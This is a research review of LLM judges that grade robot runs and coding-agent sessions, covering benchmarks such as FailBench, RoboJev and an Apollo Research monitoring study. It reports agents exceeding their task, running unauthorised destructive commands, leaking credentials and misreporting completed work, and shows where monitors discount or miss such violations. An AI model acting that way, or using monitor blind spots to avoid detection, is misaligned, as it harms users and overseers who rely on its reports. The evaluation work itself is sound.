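*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests robot judges on 2,197 runs from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated. Most teams test a judge only on data from the project that produced the judge. The runs contain 1,176 failures, about three quarters of which happened naturally. In the rest, someone staged the mistake or altered a successful recording. The team kept each source's labels, inspected about a quarter of the runs by hand, and replaced any inspected run whose label was wrong or unclear. They also dropped the middle category, such as "suboptimal" or "partial progress", from several sources. This probably makes the test easier than everyday grading.

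The 13 judges include six general-purpose models, two trained for robot work in general, and five tuned to detect failures. Gemini 3 Flash came first with 0.77, averaged over the 13 sources that contain both outcomes. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, followed with 0.75 and GPT-4o with 0.69. The results varied much more between sources than between the two best judges:

| Source and type of task | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B | Mean of all 13 judges |
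|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC, staged grasping and placing errors | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| PhAIL, moving items between bins | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| UR5-Fail, tabletop picking, placing and pushing | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| ArmnetBench, stacking, inserting, clipping, folding | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| RH20T, mixed tasks with a person steering the arm | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| REASSEMBLE, fitting parts to an assembly board | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

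Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the evidence each verdict requires. Judges do well when an object visibly ends up in the right or wrong place, but they do little better than chance when success depends on contact, such as whether a peg is fully seated or the gripper has closed on something. No judge in the main comparison exceeded 0.60 on assembly.

The low assembly scores fit this explanation but don't establish it. The team also mention the small parts and unfamiliar board as possible causes. They did not label the runs by the kind of evidence needed, so the general claim about contact rests on their reading of individual errors. The easy sources may also be easy for other reasons. In PhAIL, 61 of the 67 failures are timeouts, and an item still in the first bin is easy to see. Four of the sources contain force or sound recordings, which none of the 13 judges received.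 Giving judges these recordings would test the explanation more directly.

### Tuned judges and the RoboFAC score

Tuning a model to detect robot failures did not help it on other people's robots. Navasardyan and colleagues ran each of the five tuned judges against the model it was built from, with the same prompt and inputs:

| Tuned judge | Balanced accuracy | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
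| RoboReward 8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback 8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC 7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense | 0.503 | 0.506 |

All five scored lower, though the differences for Guardian and FailSense are too small to be meaningful. Guardian nearly tied because of two sources that its developers had released. On the other eleven sources, it scored 0.596, compared with 0.639 for its base model.

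RoboFAC's developers had reported an accuracy of 80.6%, which is hard to square with 0.514. On FailBench's sample of the RoboFAC data, which has 30 failures and 30 successes, the judge caught every failure but recognised only two successes. Its balanced accuracy was therefore

(30/30 + 2/30) / 2 = 0.533

The original test had 960 failures and 244 successes. With the same two rates, plain accuracy on that mix would be

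(960/1204) × 1.000 + (244/1204) × 0.067 = 0.811

This is within half a point of the published figure. Of the 1204 runs, 960 were failures, so a program that printed "failure" every time would have scored 79.7%. The published score was probably accurate, and almost all of it came from the high share of failures in the test.

ViFailback's test set is even more lopsided, with 445 failures and 55 successes. Answering "failure" every time would score 89.0%, one point below the published score of an untuned Qwen3-VL model.

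### Reasoning length and the direction of the errors

Navasardyan and colleagues measured the length of Gemma 4's reasoning, which is open to inspection. Wrong verdicts came with 1,868 characters of reasoning on average and right ones with 1,464. They conclude that more reasoning effort does not fix the judge's errors, but they never varied the effort. Hard runs probably cause both long reasoning and wrong answers, so the extra reasoning may have been harmless and could even have helped. They also argue that too little reasoning on the hard runs can't be the cause of the errors, but those runs might have needed more than they got. Separating these possibilities would require varying the amount of reasoning on the same runs. The length comparison also covers only one model.

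The team also read some of the errors and reported that Gemma 4 tended to judge runs as successful. It often identified the doubtful point but passed the run anyway. In one case, its reasoning raised the question of whether a toy was in a drawer or only at the opening, but left it unresolved. In another, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and Gemma 4 wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl. In a third, one camera made some grapes appear to be in the gripper while two others showed them on the table, and Gemma 4 relied on the first camera.

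These examples resemble the over-crediting found in judges of web agents, but they are weak evidence of a general tendency to over-credit. The team examined a small share of the errors, mostly from one model, without a fixed protocol, and warns that nothing in this part of its work is statistically supported. One source, REFLECT, consists of 30 staged failures, and seven of the 13 judges graded more than half of them as successes. Because REFLECT contains no real successes, its results can't show whether a judge favours success or can't tell success from failure. RoboFAC and ViFailback also consist mostly of failures.

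Wu and Gao's grader is also more likely to fail a success than to pass a failure. They tested it on 100 real robot videos with human labels, half of them successes. It correctly failed 45 of the 50 failures but passed only 33 of the 50 successes. Its balanced accuracy of 0.78 is almost the same as that of the best judge in FailBench, but that judge's errors were mostly in passing failures. The prompt's strict wording, which allows a 1 "only if the task is fully completed", may be one reason for this difference. The model and the videos also differ, so the cause is unclear.

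Wu and Gao conclude that their grader under-reports success, but that depends on the policy. With these error rates, the share of runs it passes is

0.66 × true success rate + 0.10 × (1 − true success rate)

A policy that succeeds half the time would appear to succeed 38% of the time. At a true success rate of about 23%, the two kinds of error cancel, and below that the grader overstates the success rate. The average gap of 1.73 points is surprisingly small unless most of the seven policies succeed on roughly 20–25% of their attempts. Wu and Gao checked the grader on real videos but used it on generated ones, where its error rates are unknown, so other errors may also be cancelling.

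### Cropping the image and taking a vote

A peg and its hole may occupy only a few dozen pixels in an image of the whole table. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore added a step before grading. A model receives four frames and the instruction, but not the outcome, and draws a rectangle around the region that should show whether the robot succeeded. The judge then grades the video cropped to that rectangle, though images from moving cameras are not cropped.

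Cropping raised mean balanced accuracy from 0.773 to 0.797 when Gemini 3 Flash filled both roles. It corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The gain was largest on a simulated source with a wide view, from 0.693 to 0.800. Accuracy fell on four sources, including PhAIL, and rose only from 0.567 to 0.591 on assembly.

Cropping seems to help by removing distractions rather than by showing the object at a larger size. In a further test, Gemma 4 was the judge and Gemini drew the rectangles. Cropping raised Gemma 4's score from 0.768 to 0.787. Blacking out everything outside the rectangle, without cropping, gave 0.784, and enlarging the crop to the original size gave 0.774.

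The improvement from cropping is real but small compared with other things that affect the score. Gemma 4 scored 0.75 in the main comparison and 0.768 in this experiment before any cropping. That difference is almost as large as the one from cropping, and it may come solely from the team's switch to the most deterministic settings for this experiment.

Voting achieved about as much. A majority vote of the three strongest judges scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, at about three times the cost. On assembly, the vote scored only 0.55. A majority vote fails whenever two of the three judges are wrong, even if the third is right. This limited the gain from voting, which had looked promising because all three judges were wrong together on only 134 runs.

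### RoboJev and the probability of success

A verdict of pass or fail hides how sure the judge was. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, released an open judge in October that returns a probability instead. It takes ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any others. It writes no explanation. A single pass through the model produces one raw score for the word "true" and one for "false", and a formula converts them. Leaving out two tiny correction terms, it is

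p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score for "true" − score for "false") / 0.9))

If "true" scores 1.8 points higher, dividing by a temperature of 0.9 gives 2, so p is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Chen chose the temperature by fitting the probabilities to recorded outcomes on separate validation data.

Chen then tested the probability calibration. The measure sorts runs into ten bins by stated probability and averages the gaps between each bin's average probability and its actual share of successes, weighting each bin by its number of runs. On 268 runs by the SO-101, a robot arm that also appears in the training data, the average gap was 0.032. On 459 runs from laboratories and robots left out of the robot-specific training, it was 0.148, and RoboJev often gave probabilities that were too low. The Brier score rose from 0.033 to 0.162, which is still better than the 0.245 a judge would get by always answering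 "57%", the share of successes.

RoboJev still ordered the unfamiliar runs fairly well, giving a random success a higher probability than a random failure 89% of the time. Its probabilities can therefore help sort runs for review in a new laboratory, but a developer who wants to read 0.7 as a 70% chance needs some labelled runs from that laboratory first. Even the good result on the SO-101 may slightly overstate RoboJev's performance, because Chen had looked at the test sets during development.

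The same study includes some of the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026, although they received only four frames:

| Judge | Frames from main camera | SO-101, balanced accuracy | Other laboratories and robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 10 | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| RoboJev's base model | 10 | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

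RoboJev's tuning helped on the familiar robot but not elsewhere, much as in FailBench. But the general-purpose models, which had not had RoboJev's training, also lost 14 to 18 points between the two sets, so the second set must be harder or have less reliable labels. Navasardyan and colleagues, who drew on the same collection, note that its makers document no human check of the labels.

The scores above 90% don't show that newer models have solved the problem. The SO-101 runs come from ArmnetBench, and the best judge in FailBench scored 0.78 on ArmnetBench runs in the main comparison and at most 0.83 in the cropping experiments. FailBench used only the strongest of ArmnetBench's seven policies, while Chen used all seven, and weak policies tend to fail in more obvious ways. One person also labelled 200 videos from public datasets for Chen, but could not tell the outcome in 65. RoboJev was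 right on 93.3% of the other 135, but a judge in daily use would also have to grade the unclear ones.

### Scores for partial progress

A graded score can be more useful for training than a pass/fail verdict, because it rewards a policy for partial progress. Lee and colleagues found that policies in simulation learned faster from a judge's progress scores than from its pass/fail verdicts. Their scale runs from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met), and a 4 means that the robot missed one minor requirement.

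The test covered 22 models and 2,831 runs. RoboReward 8B had the lowest mean absolute error, 0.665 points, followed by GPT-5 mini with 0.691, while GPT-5 had 0.811 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.851. Errors of this size matter because a single point separates a near miss from a success. The errors varied widely with the robot and the camera. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one subset and 1.366 on another.

Robot datasets contain few failures, so Lee and colleagues created many of this test's low-scored examples by pairing successful videos with a different instruction or cutting them off early. A person then confirmed each label. Errors were larger on the 1,000 runs with natural failures, at 0.768 for RoboReward and 1.234 for Gemini 3 Pro. A lower error also doesn't guarantee better verdicts. Tuning reduced the error of RoboReward's base model from 0.892 to 0.665, but the base and tuned models had the same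 balanced accuracy, 0.71, on FailBench's sample of these same runs.

A judge's error seems to predict how well a policy learns. Across three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a judge's accuracy and the final success rate of the policy trained with it. The real-robot results above are consistent with this, but they compare only two judges.

Another common test is whether a judge's score rises steadily during a successful video, but this is a poor guide to whether the judge can recognise failure. Liang and colleagues trained one version of Robometer only to predict progress, and another also to compare pairs of runs, including failed ones. On successful videos, the scores of both versions correlated strongly with time (0.93 and 0.94). But when ranking failed, partly successful and successful runs, the first version's agreement with the true order was 0.31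 and the second's was 0.64, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Even a judge that ranks runs well needs the right cut-off to separate successes from failures. In Chen's test on other laboratories and robots, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 82% of the time, but its balanced accuracy with a cut-off of 0.5 was only 59.8%.

The error also depends on how the developer obtains the number. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods on 497 successful runs, using the same open model, Qwen3-VL 8B. Asking the model to write a progress percentage for each frame gave a mean absolute error of 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the probability of the word "True" as the answer to whether the robot had completed the task reduced the error to 0.126. Part of that gain may come from the set-up, because the first method shows the frames in shuffled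 order and the second rescales each run so that its highest score is 1. The rescaling suits successful runs, but it would also give a failed run a score of 1 at its highest point. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, asking for the percentage worked better than using the probability.

The score can depend on how the developer words the task. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 2,390 real robot runs with 21,673 rewordings of their instructions. Rewording alone changed the progress scores substantially and could change a grade from failure to success. Larger models and explicit reasoning did not reliably help. Judges trained on robot runs were much more stable, but a judge can be stable without being accurate, for example by grading nearly every run a failure.

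## Experiments with planted failures of known severity

Human labels and recorded outcomes usually show whether a run succeeded, but seldom how bad a failure was. A team that reviews thousands of coding runs needs to know the severity, because printing a test password and deleting a customer database both count as failures. Some researchers therefore plant failures by editing an existing run so that the agent does something wrong at a known step, then give the edited run to the judge. Because they chose the failure, they know roughly how serious it is and can check whether the judge's score matches that severity.

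*Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is the most direct test of severity scores on agent runs. In the study, 16 models graded 2,904 coding-agent runs from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic, irreversible harm to an organisation).

### How Apollo Research built its test

The runs began as real coding sessions, some from an internal collection and others from a public dataset called SWE-chat. A language model edited each session to insert a failure, and a filter dropped implausible results, such as a tool result with no matching tool call. There were five kinds of failure:

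- Exposed credentials: the agent writes a password or key into a source file, a log or a reply.
- Exposed personal data: the agent reveals, stores or sends personal information in a way that lets the wrong people reach it.
- Undesirable deletions: the agent runs a destructive command that the user did not authorise.
- Instruction-following failures: the agent ignores a limit or a correction from the user.
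- Safety and security issues: the agent introduces an exploitable weakness, such as weak login checks, or acts beyond its authority.

Each judge received the whole run and a rubric for one kind of failure, but no information about what the editor had inserted, where, or how severe it was meant to be. This is easier than open-ended review, where a judge must also work out what kind of failure might have occurred. The five rubrics use different criteria, such as how much access a leaked key gives or whether anyone can undo a deletion, but a given score should represent comparable harm in all of them.

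The editing model sometimes missed its target severity, so Apollo Research set the reference labels with a separate pipeline instead of using the targets. Several models, given the details of the planted failure, assigned, reviewed and corrected each grade in stages. The team adjusted this pipeline until it matched their own judgement in 99 of the 100 cases they reviewed by hand.

### Order and distance

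Apollo Research reports both Spearman correlation and mean absolute error because developers use severity scores in two ways. A reviewer with time for only the 50 worst runs needs the runs ranked correctly, while a team that reviews every run scored above 8 needs accurate scores.

Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the runs best, with a correlation of 0.90. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked them almost as well at about 40% of the cost. GPT-5.5 ranked them slightly less well than Opus 4.8, but its scores were as accurate. Both models' scores differed from the reference by about 0.9 points on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strongest Gemini model. Apollo Research recommends Gemini 3 Flash as the cheap option, at $0.04 per run compared with $0.42 for Opus 4.8.

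The results also varied by kind of failure. Nearly every judge did better on deletions, and most did worst on ignored instructions. A single judge's correlation could vary by about 0.15 between kinds of failure, and its error by about 0.9 points, which is as much as the best judges' average error. This may be because a destructive command is usually visible in one line of the run, while noticing an ignored instruction requires comparing what the user asked for with everything the agent did afterwards.

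### Two runs and an alert threshold

Apollo Research gives two examples of how far the judges disagreed. In one, an agent was asked to fix a bug and write tests, but it ran a full production pipeline, made hard-to-reverse changes to production data, and incurred API costs. The reference severity is 8, although the team also considers 7 justifiable. In the other, an agent committed a website token to a configuration file. The agent correctly noted that tokens of this type are public by design, and the reference severity is 2.

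A developer could turn a scale into a yes-or-no decision by sending every run scored 7 or higher to a person. Apollo Research uses 7 as an example of such a cutoff but does not recommend that value.

| Judge | Production run (reference 8) | Public token (reference 2) | Result with a threshold of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 | Misses the production run |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 | Misses the production run |
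| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 | Misses the production run |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | Misses the production run |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 | Right on both |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 | Right on both |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 | False alarm on the token |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | not given | 8 | False alarm on the token |

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest judges overall, each get one of the two runs wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro gets both right, although Apollo Research advises against using it alone. The runs show how large an individual error can be when the average error is below one point, but two runs chosen to illustrate disagreement are not enough to rank the judges.

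Lowering the threshold to 5 would correct Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.4 would then raise a false alarm. So a developer who replaces one judge with another also has to reset the threshold. No threshold would separate the two runs for Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5, because each gave both runs the same score.

The judges mostly agreed on the facts but disagreed about how much a lucky outcome excuses a risky action, and how much a bad habit matters when no secret leaks. Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the agent had exceeded its task, but called this "minor excessive agency" because the fix was correct and the pipeline finished without errors. GPT-5.5 acknowledged that the token carried few privileges and still gave a score of 7. A rubric could settle both questions in advance, for example by having the judge score the risk the agent took rather than the damage that followed.

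### Lenient and severe judges

The examples fit a wider pattern in which Claude models often identified a violation and then discounted it, especially when the work looked local or internal, or when the agent had only planned the action. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 discounted violations least. They were harsher than most other judges, but their average scores were still at or below the reference.

Family is only a rough guide, though. GPT-5.4 Nano built worst-case scenarios from routine actions, while GPT-5.4 Mini found violations and played them down. The Gemini models varied even more:

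- Gemini 2.5 Flash often scored violations as production incidents, whatever the context.
- Gemini 3.5 Flash often graded whether the agent had finished its task, and dismissed problems in sessions that looked routine.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to pass actions that nobody had explicitly forbidden, such as bypassing a human confirmation before a destructive database change.

A much smaller experiment had a similar result for one Claude model. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) edited agent runs from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, so that 16 runs broke the rubric and another 16 satisfied it. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the 16 violations, while GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14. Of the 16 runs that satisfied the rubric, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 12 correctly and the other three models each judged 15 correctly. Both gaps are only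 three runs, so either could be due to chance.

Essay grading provides much more data on judges' severity, though not on how they judge agents. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 Portuguese student essays from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by as much as 219 points, which someone choosing a judge by correlation would have missed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest, averaging 189 points below the human scores, though it was near the middle of the panel on English essays. It also gave the lowest number to the production run in Apollo Research's example, where a low number means leniency. Perhaps it tends to give low numbers on some scales, or perhaps the Portuguese and Apollo results are unrelated. In either case, a developer can't assume that a judge that is strict about essays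 will be strict about agents.

The habit can also change from one version of a model to the next. On the Portuguese essays, moving from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 raised the average score by 45 points, and moving to Sonnet 4.6 lowered it by 133. A developer who tracked an agent's severity scores across such an update might mistake a change in the judge for a change in the agent.

### Thinking and the length of the rationale

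Every judge in the Apollo Research study graded the same runs with native thinking off and with it set high. Thinking can't be switched off completely in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, so the study used a minimal setting for them. For small models, thinking raised the Spearman correlation by 0.06 to 0.09. Without thinking, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.69, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.67 and GPT-5.4 Mini 0.72. Most frontier models' rankings did not measurably change. Opus 4.8's correlation rose by 0.012, a statistically detectable but tiny gain.

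Thinking improved the distances a little more. It reduced Opus 4.8's average error by 0.12 points, from 1.00. It reduced GPT-5.5's by 0.05 points, at an extra cost of about $0.10 per run. A developer who only needs a ranking could leave thinking off for either model, but one who relies on a fixed threshold has some reason to pay for it.

Apollo Research suggests that the frontier models gained little from thinking because the prompt already makes every judge write a detailed, structured rationale. Judges typically stated their score 60–80% of the way through the answer, so even with thinking off they had written most of the rationale first. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require grading the same runs without the rationale.

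Models that wrote longer rationales did not grade better. Average length ranged from about 1,100 characters for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to about 2,800 for Sonnet 4.6. Across models, length correlated at −0.08 with error and 0.11 with ranking quality. Apollo Research concludes that longer rationales neither indicate nor cause better judgement, which is a stronger claim than the data support. With only 16 models, a true correlation of 0.5 could still produce a figure near 0.1. The models also differ in much besides length, and Apollo Research did not ask any of them to write more or less. Still, the results give developers no reason to choose a judge because it writes longer rationales.

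### Averaging different models

Averaging scores from several models improved both measures. Opus 4.8 was the best single model for ranking, with a correlation of 0.90. Adding GPT-5.5 raised the correlation to 0.91, and then adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. The lowest average error fell from about 0.9 points for one model to 0.85 for a pair and 0.82 for a trio. These gains are small for the money, since the recommended trio of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $0.89 per run. Cheaper combinations look more attractive, since Apollo Research found that two cheap models often beat one expensive model. It recommends Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.4 Nano, at $0.044 per run.

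Asking the same model again helped much less than asking a different one. Repeated calls average out random variation but do not correct a model's consistent leniency or severity, whereas different models may err in opposite directions. Even for small models, a second call to a different model was almost always a better use of money.

Averaging the recommended trio's scores helps with one of the two example runs but not the other. For the token, the three models give 3, 7 and 1, and the average of 3.7 removes GPT-5.5's false alarm at a threshold of 7. For the production run, they give 5, 7 and 6, and the average of 6 falls below the threshold, so the run is missed. Every judge scored that run below the reference score of 8, so no average of their scores could reach it.

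Apollo Research chose the best combinations of judges on the same runs it used to score them, and calls the results an upper bound. Sixteen judges make 120 possible pairs and 560 trios, so some combinations will have won partly by luck. The effect of luck should be small with nearly 3,000 runs. A bigger uncertainty is whether the same combinations would win on another company's coding sessions.

Experiments outside agent grading give mixed results on whether panels help. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families vote on how pairs of sentences relate. The models made many of the same mistakes, and the panel carried about as much information as two independent voters. It scored 72.0% on one dataset, where its best member scored 71.8%, and 77.7% on another, where its best member scored 84.2%. *SynthAVE* (2026), which checked e-commerce labels, found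 that 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but that panel still beat each of its members. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, which supports mixing providers.

Part of the difference may come from whether the judges give scores or labels. When one judge scores a run too high and another too low, their average can land near the right number, but a vote between labels can't produce a value in between. The panels also differ in membership, since Kohli counted every judge, including the weaker ones, whereas Apollo Research's headline figures come from the best combinations.

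### How far to trust the reference labels

The reference pipeline uses language models, so a judge in the Apollo Research study scores well by agreeing with other models. The hand review of 100 cases partly protects against this, but the team revised the pipeline until it passed, and reviewing a proposed grade is a weaker test than scoring the run without seeing one. Since the team accepts either 7 or 8 for the production run, some labels could reasonably move by a point. The best judges' average error is about that size, so the labels may be too imprecise to distinguish between them.

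Knowledge of the planted failure could also raise the reference score, because the pipeline can't overlook the failure and may give it more weight than someone who comes across it in a long session. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 discounted least and still averaged at or below the reference. The scores alone can't show whether the judges underrate harm or the reference overrates it.

The same problem affects the measured overlap between judges. Apollo Research computed each judge's residual, the reference score minus the judge's score, and correlated the residuals of each pair of judges. The correlations reached 0.78 within the Claude family and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. High values suggest shared blind spots, but an error in the reference enters every judge's residual for that run. Write the reference as the true severity plus an error e, and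 the scores of two judges as the true severity plus their own errors, b₁ and b₂. The residuals are then

e − b₁ and e − b₂

If all three errors are independent, the reference error has variance v, and each judge's error has variance s, the correlation between the residuals is

v / (v + s)

When the judges' error variance equals the reference's, the correlation between their measured errors is 0.5, even though the judges share no mistakes. When their variance is a third of the reference's, the correlation is 0.75. The inflation is greatest for accurate judges, because their own errors are small compared with the shared error from the reference labels. Several of the Claude and GPT models are among the most accurate, so some of the apparent similarity within each model family could come from errors in the reference labels.

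The scores from Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, higher than any judge's correlation with the reference. The two models may share habits, or both may track true severity more closely than the reference does. Independent human scores on a few hundred runs would help distinguish between these explanations.

The reference may also favour mixed-provider averages. Apollo Research does not name the models in its pipeline, but if they come from several providers, an average across those providers would resemble the reference partly because the team built both in the same way. This might affect how much mixed averages beat repeated calls, but it wouldn't fully explain why they do, since repeated calls can't correct a constant bias under any reference.

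Finally, only 45 of the 2,904 runs (1.5%) have a reference severity of 10, the top of the scale, because it is hard to insert a catastrophe plausibly into an ordinary session. The overall correlations and errors are therefore weak evidence of how well judges score these runs, which are the ones a developer would least want a judge to miss.

### Whether the score falls when the work gets worse

A judge can also fail by not reacting to a fault. In *Time to REFLECT*, Leyao Wang, Yanan He and colleagues (2026) tested this on research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. A language model inserted one fault into a step or a passage, and two annotators checked that only the edited version contained the fault. The judge scored each version separately and passed only if it gave the original a higher score.

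The best judges scored the original run above the version with the planted fault for 45.7% of reasoning faults, 54.5% of tool-use faults and 47.5% of faults in the final report. Ties count as failures, and many judges probably gave both versions the same score, so these figures don't show that the judges were guessing. Qwen3-32B did not score the original higher for any of the 140 reasoning faults, which would be very unlikely with random guessing. A single bad step in a long run often has no effect on the overall score.

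Grading individual steps raised GPT-5.4's result on faults in the research process from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. But it made some faults harder to notice, such as a report that drifts off its topic, because no single passage shows them. *Time to REFLECT* required the original runs to be free only of the fault in question, so both the original and altered versions could contain other flaws that kept their scores close.

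Scores can also fall too little when an agent gets much worse. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, degraded a customer-service agent by changing settings such as its step limit, and compared the judge's scores with a mostly programmed check of whether the agent had completed the task. The agent's measured success fell from 0.66 with the good settings to 0.05 with the degraded ones, while the judge's score, converted to the same 0-to-1 scale, fell only from 0.54 to 0.21. The judge's score also covers service quality, so the two numbers need not match exactly, but reading 0.21 as a success rate would overstate the degraded agent's success about fourfold.

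The judge still separated the working versions from the broken ones perfectly. Its ranking became unreliable only when agents had similar success rates. In a comparison of 25 agent set-ups, Bodhwani and colleagues found that the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, ranked the less successful agent higher in 31% of pairs whose success rates differed by less than 0.1, compared with under 1% of pairs that were far apart. A pooled score did no better on the close pairs, ranking 38% of them wrongly. Developers often compare two versions of the same agent, which are likely to have similar success rates.

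### Grading the clean run as well

A judge that flags a planted fault may not have noticed it. It might have flagged the same run without the fault, and the only way to find out is to grade the original too. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, did this with a simulated support desk, where a script produced 100 correct runs and a program planted one of six faults at a known step. The measure, called paired discrimination, is

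share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

The judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model. When given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on which of four fault types they contained. None of these faults changes the reply, so the judge received the same text for each faulty run and its original, and its paired discrimination was zero. When the same model was given every step and instructed to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

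The judge did much worse when the agent followed the procedure and then added an invented promise to its reply, catching only nine of 50 runs. Eight of those nine contained the same sentence, an apology with a voucher. The other three invented sentences appeared in 42 runs, and the judge flagged only one. In one run the agent announced that it had cancelled a subscription, although the record mentioned no subscription. The judge checked and approved all six steps and reported no fault, with a confidence of 0.92. Taking the majority of three calls did not help, because in 32 of the 42 runs it missed, none of the three calls had flagged a fault.

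Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, applied paired discrimination to agents that read patient records and propose medical orders. The 416 faulty runs covered eight types of error, such as the wrong patient, a skipped laboratory test or a dose ten times too high. Written rules, not a language model, assigned each error one of four levels of potential harm, although no clinician reviewed the levels. Six open models judged the runs. These are the averages when the judge had instructions to check each step:

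| What the judge saw | Paired discrimination, answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, answer changed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Plus the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Plus the responses from the patient record | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Plus the agent's stated reasons | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The responses from the record had the largest effect on false alarms. Showing judges the agent's reasons did not help them detect errors that left the answer unchanged, and made them worse at detecting errors that changed it. Most of that drop was in detecting misreported values. A judge that reads a confident explanation of a wrong number may be less likely to check the number, much as judges of web agents repeated the agents' false claims in the experiment by Lù and colleagues.

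The results for the most harmful errors show why the clean runs matter. With a general instruction to assess the run, judges that saw only the final answer missed just 11% of the errors at the highest harm level. None of those errors changed the answer, so the judges were flagging these answers whether or not the run contained an error. Judges that saw the whole run missed a similar share, 8%, but flagged far fewer clean runs. There are only 12 errors at this level, and the judges gave a yes-or-no verdict, not a severity score. Ghafouri's reference for harm was made without language models, but it isn't used to test a numeric severity scale. Apollo Research does test such a scale, using a reference made by models.

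Together, the judges and a rule-based checker caught 97% of the planted errors. The checker could look up values in the full patient record, while the judges had to take them from the run. The checker's false alarms are harder to assess because Ghafouri selected the clean runs using the same checker, which ensured that it raised none on them.

### Planted and natural failures

Detection rates for planted faults may not carry over to an agent's own mistakes. Mohammadi also let a language model handle 60 support cases without planting any faults. Programmed checks found 13 failures, all cases where the agent stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops. The planted stops end with a holding message, whereas in the seven natural cases the judge missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote an answer that read like a resolution.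 Thirteen cases from one small model are weak evidence for a general rate, but the difference is in the same direction as in Lee and colleagues' work on robot videos, where scoring errors were larger on natural failures than on the full test set.

Planting a convincing failure can also require a lot of human work. Dev and colleagues had to correct 14 of the 16 runs in which GPT-4o was supposed to make an agent break the rubric, mainly because its safety training interfered with writing the violation. They had to correct only 2 of the 16 runs in which it was supposed to make the agent follow the rubric. The harmful failures that developers most need to test are among the hardest for an editing model to produce. Apollo Research screened its edited sessions for plausibility, but a plausible planted failure can still be easier to spot than a natural one. The difference could be measured by also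 grading a sample of unedited sessions in which people had independently found failures.

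## Tests that repeat the grading or change the prompt and scale

A developer can test a judge's consistency by grading the same run twice, or by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the numbers on the scale, and counting how many grades change. In the few repeat tests on agent runs, current judges changed roughly 3–4% of their verdicts. Most tests of wording and scales used text answers instead of agent runs, and some of the wording or scale changes altered far more than 3–4% of the grades.

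### Grading the same thing again

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce exactly the same answer. On a provider's servers it often doesn't, because small rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is picked, and everything the judge writes after that token may differ.

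*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) has the clearest repeat test on agent runs. A program found 774 runs in which the agent had not touched every file it should have covered. Claude Opus 4.8, at high reasoning effort, judged whether the agent had admitted this, failed to mention it or claimed full coverage. It graded each run eight times from identical input and gave the same verdict all eight times on 705 runs (91.1%). A single verdict matched the majority of the eight 97.7% of the time. On the other 69 runs, an average of about two of the eight verdicts differed from the majority. These figures imply that two gradings would differ on between 3% and 4% of all runs. GPT-5.5 graded the checklists in *SkillForgeBench* about as consistently.

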